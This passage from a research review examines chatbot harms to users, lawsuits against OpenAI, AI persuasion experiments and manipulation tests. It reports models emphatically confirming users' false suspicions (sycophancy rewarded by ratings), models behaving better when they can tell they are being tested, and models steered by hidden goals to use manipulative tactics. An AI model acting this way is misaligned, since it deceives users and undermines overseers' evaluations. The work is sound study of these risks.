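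OpenAI warned that small changes in method could greatly alter these estimates. Suppose, for example, that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector catches 630 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, bringing the total to roughly 1,630, more than twice the true number. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People have breakdowns without chatbots, and OpenAI offered no comparison with people who don't use them.

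The improvements look real, though their size depends on whether an automated grader or clinicians did the judging. On the psychosis and mania test, the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of about 89%. Clinicians found only 39% fewer bad answers, even though they were comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. The clinicians rated a different set of answers, so the two results needn't match, but an automated grader's scores may partly reflect how well a model follows OpenAI's written guidelines. The clinicians sometimes disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time.

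### The OpenAI and MIT trial on loneliness

Researchers need an experiment to find out what chatbots do to people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people over four weeks. The researchers asked everyone to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

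On average, people ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot caused either change or whether holidays and the season did.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. This result worries people most, but it is also the trial's hardest to explain, because the participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might use the chatbot more and see their friends less, without either causing the other. Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

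In the randomised comparisons, after the researchers allowed for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. The engaging voice did no worse than plain text, even though it might seem the most likely to get people hooked. This supports watching how people use a product, because a developer could easily have guessed wrong from the design.

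For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In a study led by Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives. They count someone as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

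The study used 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this potential. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

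The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't tell the chatbot.

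The false beliefs mostly began as users' own suspicions, and Claude seldom invented them. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. It is debatable whether this counts as manipulation, since the user asked for confirmation and the model had no evident aim of its own. But the user's judgement still suffers, and Google's threshold could easily miss this harm because it covers models that change beliefs, while these conversations mostly strengthened beliefs that people already had.

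Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. People who had apparently come to believe something false were also unusually satisfied, though people who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it were not. This fits what happened with GPT-4o, where OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to its training. A company that trains on user satisfaction can make this problem worse while its satisfaction ratings improve.

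Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. When they used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The usual training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may therefore do little to change how often models give such answers.

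In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common over the year to late 2025. The rise was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more willing to confide in them, or different people were leaving ratings.

The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over time. The check on its classifier was also fairly lenient, since more than 95% of ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, and a mild case rated as moderate would meet that standard. The figures are better for comparing topics such as relationships and software than for counting victims.

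### What the states allege

US states have begun to argue in court that companies are responsible for this sort of behaviour. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. A month later, Kentucky brought the first state case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accuses the company behind Character.AI, an app for creating chatbot characters, of preying on children and leading them to harm themselves.

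Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they suppressed internal safety warnings and marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The state wants damages and an end to the practices. Florida prosecutors are also conducting a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

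Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT encourages paranoia, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, as reported by Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. (Given what Phang and colleagues found, the average is not very reassuring about the heaviest users.)

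Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November. Its lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, but they still have to prove their claims. The number also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October cases share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages.

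### How well the tools work

Developers can start by writing down how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update was released, so the rule achieved little without a test to enforce it. In October 2025 OpenAI made the rules more explicit, stating, for example, that its models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be connected with mental distress.

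OpenAI now tests for some of this. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, it introduced sets of test conversations for emotional reliance and mental health and made both subjects a standard part of testing future models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes conversations in which no single message reveals that a user is in danger, so the model has to work it out from context. On tests for users under 18, Astra did better than the previous model in all six categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

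OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, which helps it tell whether a new model is better than an old one, but the results don't measure how often users get a bad answer. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. This is a reason to keep checking models after release, though it weakens behaviour tests as much as capability tests.

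Monitoring worked quickly for GPT-4o because the change was sudden and many people were using the model. Gradual problems are harder. Sharma and colleagues had a year of data and still couldn't explain the rise they found. Long conversations are also difficult, and OpenAI has said its safeguards can fall short in them. It later estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of hard, long conversations about self-harm and suicide.

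Some dangers only become visible across several conversations. OpenAI has developed short safety summaries to catch these by carrying warning signs from one chat to the next. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, so the safeguard seems to do little harm to ordinary use. For now, it covers only self-harm and harm to others.

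Usage policies and investigations are aimed at people who misuse a model to influence others. OpenAI still publishes reports on the campaigns it disrupts, such as one from 8 October 2026 on "false front" operations, listed on its *Safety* news page. These reports are evidence that a company catches some campaigns, but nobody knows how many it misses. The effect of OpenAI's limits on political campaigning is even harder to measure, because a campaigner who reads the rules and picks another company's model leaves no trace.

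Liability gives companies a financial reason to use the other tools. The best evidence that it can work comes from social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Levy reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. But the settlement came many years after teenagers started using those apps, and someone usually has to be harmed before a case can go to court. Many of the claims against OpenAI also concern what it told the public about safety, so a company might respond partly by promising less.

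### People who set out to persuade, and models with public weights

The main objection is that most of these tools act after release and protect the person using the chatbot. In an influence campaign, that person is the manipulator. A model could pass every test for sycophancy and emotional reliance and still write ten thousand misleading letters to voters, who would never see the conversation that produced them. In experiments, AI-written messages can be as persuasive as human ones, so the letters might well work. The study by Sharma and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of misuse, because they removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

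A developer can close the campaign's account, but usually only after some of the letters have gone out. OpenAI took about three days to notice and begin reversing a change to its own model, even though millions of people were using it openly. People running a covert campaign try to avoid attention, so finding them would probably take longer.

Supporters can fairly answer that some of their tools can be used before release. A sycophancy test could have stopped the GPT-4o update before anyone outside OpenAI used it. They can add that a capability threshold does nothing about weaker models that millions of people already rely on, and nearly all the evidence from real conversations comes from those models. This is a good argument for having behaviour tests as well as thresholds, but it doesn't show that a company can do without thresholds, since a model that behaves well with its users may still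 be very useful to a propagandist.

The objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can train away good behaviour as well as refusals. The developer's last real chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to publish, and it has to base that decision on what the model could do in someone else's hands. Even then, one company's threshold does nothing about capable models that others have already published.

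## Whether AI persuasion can cause severe harm

Withholding a persuasive model, or its weights, makes sense only if AI persuasion could do damage on the scale the frameworks are meant to prevent. People who argue about this often conflate three questions: whether models persuade better than people, whether the effects last, and whether they would occur outside studies that pay people to engage with the model. By late 2026 there was good evidence that models can out-persuade people in text conversations and some evidence that a small part of the effect lasts for months, but very little evidence from outside paid studies.

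### Models against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a model or a human. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

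The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
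| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These are points of average agreement, so a 13-point effect doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. But among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research each, with a £1,000 prize for the most persuasive. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

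The models won mostly because they wrote more. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies to match, the models only tied with the coached debaters. The slowed models also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive each group was. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

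An advantage that depends on fast typing may not carry over to phone calls or doorsteps, where canvassers normally work. The human persuaders also couldn't paste prepared text, as a real campaign worker could. Everyone was talking to a stranger, so the results don't show that a model would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The model's effect was three times as large, but giving away up to £1 is very different from handing over one's savings.

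Earlier contests used weaker opponents. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could tailor its arguments to each person during a debate. Schoenegger and colleagues had models compete against online workers who earned a bonus for persuading well. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, both studies suggested that some models could match or beat ordinary people, but left open how models would do against experts.

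Political campaigns mostly rely on adverts, which are much cheaper than debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots in August 2025 with a 30-to-60-second video arguing for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from an earlier study.

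That earlier study, by a team that included the same three researchers, found chatbots and adverts about equally persuasive. Better models may explain the change. The newer chatbots also wrote more per conversation (a median of 614 words, up from about 280), which fits the finding about volume. In both comparisons, the chatbots had more time than the adverts, because a conversation takes longer than a one-minute video.

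### What raises persuasion, and what it costs in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of what makes models persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The researchers measured opinions before and after each conversation and compared them with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

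Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size; OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

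Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is fairly strong evidence that tailoring is a minor part of the problem, at least for policy opinions, although many fears about AI propaganda concern messages tailored to each voter's weaknesses. There is reason for caution about the advice on facts, because Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-4.1 much less persuasive.

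The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist could therefore achieve this effect without a leading developer's newest model.

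Accuracy fell as persuasiveness increased. The researchers rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, they rated 62% as accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by an estimated 16 points on average, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

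The falsehoods were probably a by-product of the demand for many facts. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot that needs a huge number of facts will eventually run out of good ones. A rule against deliberate lying would therefore miss much of the harm. If a developer could keep a model accurate under pressure to produce facts, the model might lose little of its persuasive power.

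### Votes, petitions and other actions

People's views of well-known candidates seem harder to change than their views of policies. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 100-point scale, before and after about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one candidate. Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. Few people changed how they planned to vote.

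The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved roughly 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less. The biggest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Many of them had probably never formed a firm view on the subject, which suggests that the danger is greatest in referendums, local contests and elections with unfamiliar candidates.

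Even the small American effect compares well with that of ordinary campaigning. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the two measures differ, since a voter can warm to a candidate by three points and still vote for the opponent. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In a covert campaign voters wouldn't know, and these experiments don't show whether that would make the effect larger or smaller.

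In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions after talking to AI models. The models talked to 14,779 British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required people to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

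The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Filling a conversation with information was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't.

This affects which harms are plausible. A violent movement doesn't have to convert its opponents if it can get sympathisers to act, and a test of opinion change would largely miss a model's ability to get them to act. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so getting sympathisers to sign is very weak evidence that a model could get them to attack somebody.

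### How long the effects last

Several teams have recontacted participants about a month later and found that a third or slightly more of the persuasive effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained in their 2025 study of policy issues, and Vargiu and Nai report roughly a third for the American voters.

Most of the persuasive effect had disappeared by the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers who had compared models with experts resurveyed 2,782 participants from their policy experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

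The 1.9 points are unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and it is surprising that a 14-minute chat still has any effect after most of a year. But by then the models' lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. A single conversation therefore matters most shortly before a decision. A campaign that talks to voters in the final week could keep much of its effect until they vote, while one that talks to them in the spring would lose most of it by autumn.

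Some changes in belief may last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, with no sign of fading after two months. Someone who learns that a specific piece of evidence was wrong may have less reason to return to their old view than someone who hears a good argument for higher taxes.

All these figures come from people who had one or a few conversations. Millions of people talk to the same chatbot every day, and repetition could either keep the effect from fading or make people tired of the arguments. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, which should help researchers test this. The paper predicts that repeated conversations will affect some people more than others.

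### From people reached to minds changed

Suppose a campaign shows 10 million people an advert inviting them to discuss a policy with its chatbot. One in a hundred finishes a conversation, which makes 100,000 people. The chatbot wins over 12% of them, or 12,000. A few months later, a third of those still hold the new view:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.12 × ⅓ = 4,000

The campaign has changed the views of 4,000 people, or one in every 2,500 it reached. This result is the product of the four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles it. Some of the numbers can rise further than others.

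| Change to the example | Lasting changes of view |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| The chatbot wins over 24% instead of 12% | 8,000 |
| Nobody drifts back | 12,000 |
| The chatbot wins over everyone who finishes, permanently | 100,000 |
| Half of the people reached finish a conversation instead of 1% | 200,000 |

In this example, even an impossibly good persuader would achieve only half as much as the ordinary chatbot would with a willing audience, because the share of people who finish a conversation matters far more than the quality of the arguments.

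The 1% is realistic. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Writing two messages also requires less engagement than the 14-minute conversations in the experiment with debaters. The researchers estimated that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 lasting changes of mind, which they counted as votes.

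They also estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. That comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, where people aren't told to pay attention. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns usually have very small effects. They didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

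The same arithmetic weakens the argument that small effects could swing a close election. In the earlier example of an election with 10 million votes, a campaign whose chatbot changed one vote in every fifty conversations needed about 2.5 million conversations, so a quarter of all voters would have to talk to it. If only 1% did, the campaign would gain 2,000 votes, but it needed just over 50,000.

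The calculation changes for a chatbot that people already use, because it can reach them without advertising. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported shortly before the US midterm elections that millions of Americans were asking chatbots about the election, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Suppose 50 million people ask an assistant about politics, and its slanted answers win over 1.2% of them, a tenth of the campaign chatbot's rate. If a third of the effect lasts, the assistant has changed 200,000 people's views.

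Whoever controls a popular assistant therefore has much more influence than a campaign that rents a better model. This could be the developer, a government pressuring the developer, or an intruder who changes the model's instructions. A release threshold offers little protection against the developer, because the developer applies it and decides whether to release the model. Public tests for political slant and a record of changes to the model's instructions would be more useful.

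### Attention, trust and competing messages

Sceptics have long argued that mass persuasion is difficult because attention is scarce and convictions are hard to change. AI does little to weaken either argument. A model can write huge numbers of excellent arguments, but it can't make uninterested people read them. Most people who care about politics have already chosen a side, and anyone who listens to a campaign's chatbot will usually hear from the campaign's opponents too. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are the best evidence of AI's persuasive skill, accept much of this and note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness.

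Competition could also cancel out some of the effect. If both parties in an election use equally good models, each may win back many of the voters it loses to the other. This is less likely where only one side can afford such models, or where a developer lets its model argue for only one side.

The evidence about trust is more mixed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried, over three rounds, to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Voters who know that a chatbot belongs to the other party will probably discount what it tells them.

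Knowing that a chatbot is a machine doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues (2025) had the same chatbot introduce itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive either way. Labeling messages as AI-written, a popular proposal, may therefore do little to make them less persuasive. A label naming who paid for the message might do more, though a covert campaign would leave it off.

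### Real campaigns and fraud

During the 2026 US midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. These reports contain no estimate of how many votes AI changed.

So far, the public record on covert campaigns is closer to what sceptics would expect. OpenAI first reported on such operations in May 2024. It described five that had used its models to write posts and comments, and found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased their audience. Models could not yet beat expert persuaders, but the campaigns failed mainly because hardly anyone paid attention to them, and better arguments wouldn't have fixed that. The record also leaves out any campaign that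 nobody detected.

Fraud is different because it can succeed even if few people reply and the effect is brief. If 10 million people receive a message, 100,000 (1%) answer, and 2% of those pay $2,000 each, the criminal has 2,000 victims and $4 million. The victims may realise what has happened the next morning, but the money has gone by then. A model can hold all 100,000 conversations, so cheap labour may matter more to criminals than exceptional persuasive skill.

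Deceiving a single person can also cause severe harm. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which all the other participants, including the apparent finance chief, were AI-generated fakes. Because the employee was obeying someone who seemed to be the boss, a test of how well a model argues about policy would not have revealed this risk, although a test of impersonation might have.

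Experiments on commercial persuasion partly fill the gap between the evidence on politics and the evidence on fraud. In 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reported that models can influence what people buy. The charity experiment also shows that models can persuade people to give small sums. But researchers can't ethically try to defraud participants, so whether these results extend to large losses remains a guess.

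### Where persuasion helps

The same abilities can do a lot of good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used them to talk people out of conspiracy theories, which friends and relatives often fail to do. A model can answer the specific evidence a believer finds convincing, and it doesn't get impatient. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents.

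In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that models can also use the technique to convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Safeguards therefore have to depend on what the model is arguing for and whether its claims are true. Accuracy may be easier to enforce, because a developer can usually check facts without taking a political position.

Whether people end up better informed also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could inform people better than ordinary political advertising, which is often misleading, but it would leave someone worse informed if they would otherwise have read a good newspaper.

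### How this compares with the frameworks' definitions of severe harm

No experiment has measured harm close to the scale in OpenAI's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), so anyone who thinks persuasion could cause it has to make several inferences that go beyond the experimental results.

AI persuasion could cause severe harm by discouraging vaccination. Suppose that during an epidemic a vaccine lowers an older person's risk of dying by 1 in 1,000. A campaign would have to talk 2 million older people out of the vaccine to cause 2,000 extra deaths. That is more than 160 times the 12,000 people the invented chatbot won over at first, and all of them would have to act on their new opinion. An outside group with an advertising budget could hardly do this. A popular assistant that gave bad medical advice for a year might, though the petition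 researchers list vaccination among the behaviours that still need testing.

Fraud losses would reach $200 billion only after 50,000 campaigns like the $4 million one. One gang couldn't plausibly run that many, so fraud would probably count as severe only if OpenAI added up the losses from many separate criminals.

A changed election result is the most realistic large harm, though by itself it falls outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The evidence suggests that a campaign could change the result of a very close contest, particularly a referendum on an unfamiliar subject, by getting enough people to talk to its chatbot shortly before the vote. It doesn't show that any campaign has done so. This risk will seem worrying enough to justify a threshold to somebody who thinks a stolen election is as bad as a thousand deaths, but probably not to somebody who accepts OpenAI's definition.

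Google's threshold is easier to compare with the experiments because it concerns changes in beliefs and behaviour. Models already reliably change opinions and can get people to sign petitions and give away small sums. Nobody has shown that these effects occur in high-stakes settings, where people have more reason to be careful, or that they add to harm at a severe scale.

The experiments are least informative about influence over a few powerful people. The participants were ordinary adults, usually talking to a stranger, with nothing to lose by agreeing. A minister or a company's head of safety has advisers and more at stake, which should make them harder to persuade. But they might also consult the same assistant every day for years and come to rely on it, and a 14-minute conversation can't show what effect that would have. The calculation about reach isn't reassuring here either, because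 only one person has to be reached, and that person already uses the assistant.

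## Whether manipulation can be measured well enough to set a threshold

The political experiments give a rough idea of how much a conversation with a model can change people's views. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a test result within weeks of finishing it, and must set the threshold before seeing that result. Another team that repeated the test should also get much the same result.

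Testers measure efficacy, which is how far a model's attempts at influence change what people believe or do. They also measure propensity, which here means how often a model makes such attempts, or how often it uses manipulative tactics in them. A model can score high on one and low on the other, so a developer has to decide which one its threshold applies to.

### OpenAI's ranking test and persuasion games

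*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes and criticises three of the tests OpenAI used while it still tracked persuasion. The first, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The model writes replies to such posts, and human judges rate them against replies written by people.

The test ranks the model's replies against those of people on the forum. If judges preferred the model's reply to a randomly chosen human one 80% of the time, OpenAI could track that number from one model to the next. But the judges aren't the people who held the opinion, and rating an argument as persuasive is different from changing one's mind. Also, once a model beats nearly everyone on the forum, its score can hardly rise, so the test can't distinguish a very good writer from the "country-wide change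 agent" of OpenAI's old High level.

Kowal and colleagues object that the judges read arguments not tailored to them. The lack of tailoring may matter less than it seems, at least for opinions on policy, because personal information added less than half a point in the largest persuasion experiment.

The other two tests are games between models. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to hand over money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a particular word. These games are easy to repeat and have clear outcomes. But they are narrow and artificial, and they are evidence about people only if models respond to pressure as people do.

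### Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious test, which Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro model. The paper treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, openness and people's ability to decide for themselves.

The researchers recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India through crowd-working sites. Each person either divided an imaginary sum between a steady investment fund and a risky one, chose between two food supplements, or gave their view on a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Everyone recorded a starting view on a scale from 0 to 100.

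The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

- The control group turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.
- The "explicit steering" group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The "non-explicit steering" group talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no such instructions. The researchers told this model not to invent information or deceive anyone.

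The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, people gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or put part of a small bonus towards a cause, an investment or a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told people so at the end.

The table shows odds ratios compared with the cards. In each pair, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards, and ratios in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

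| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the original view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
| Gave up money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

Odds ratios can make an effect sound bigger than it is. In finance, 316 people in the explicit group came to hold their view much more strongly and 328 did not, so the odds were 316/328, or 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore 4.76, but the share of people affected rose from 17% to 49%, which is slightly less than triple.

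To measure propensity, the researchers had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

Using more of these tactics did not reliably change more minds. Across the twelve outcomes in the table, the two steering groups differed significantly in only three. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those that blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions were more likely to. (These are only correlations. A model may resort to guilt because the person is already resisting.)

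A developer therefore can't measure propensity as an easier substitute for efficacy. It also can't easily attribute the effect to manipulation, because most of the effect appeared without any instruction to manipulate. But both models concealed their goals, which arguably counts as manipulation under the researchers' definition.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

Among people who talked to the explicitly steered model, 59% came to hold their view much more strongly in health and 49% did in finance. These odds ratios still make Gemini look far more dangerous in finance because they compare the model with the cards, for which the figure was 58% in health and 17% in finance.

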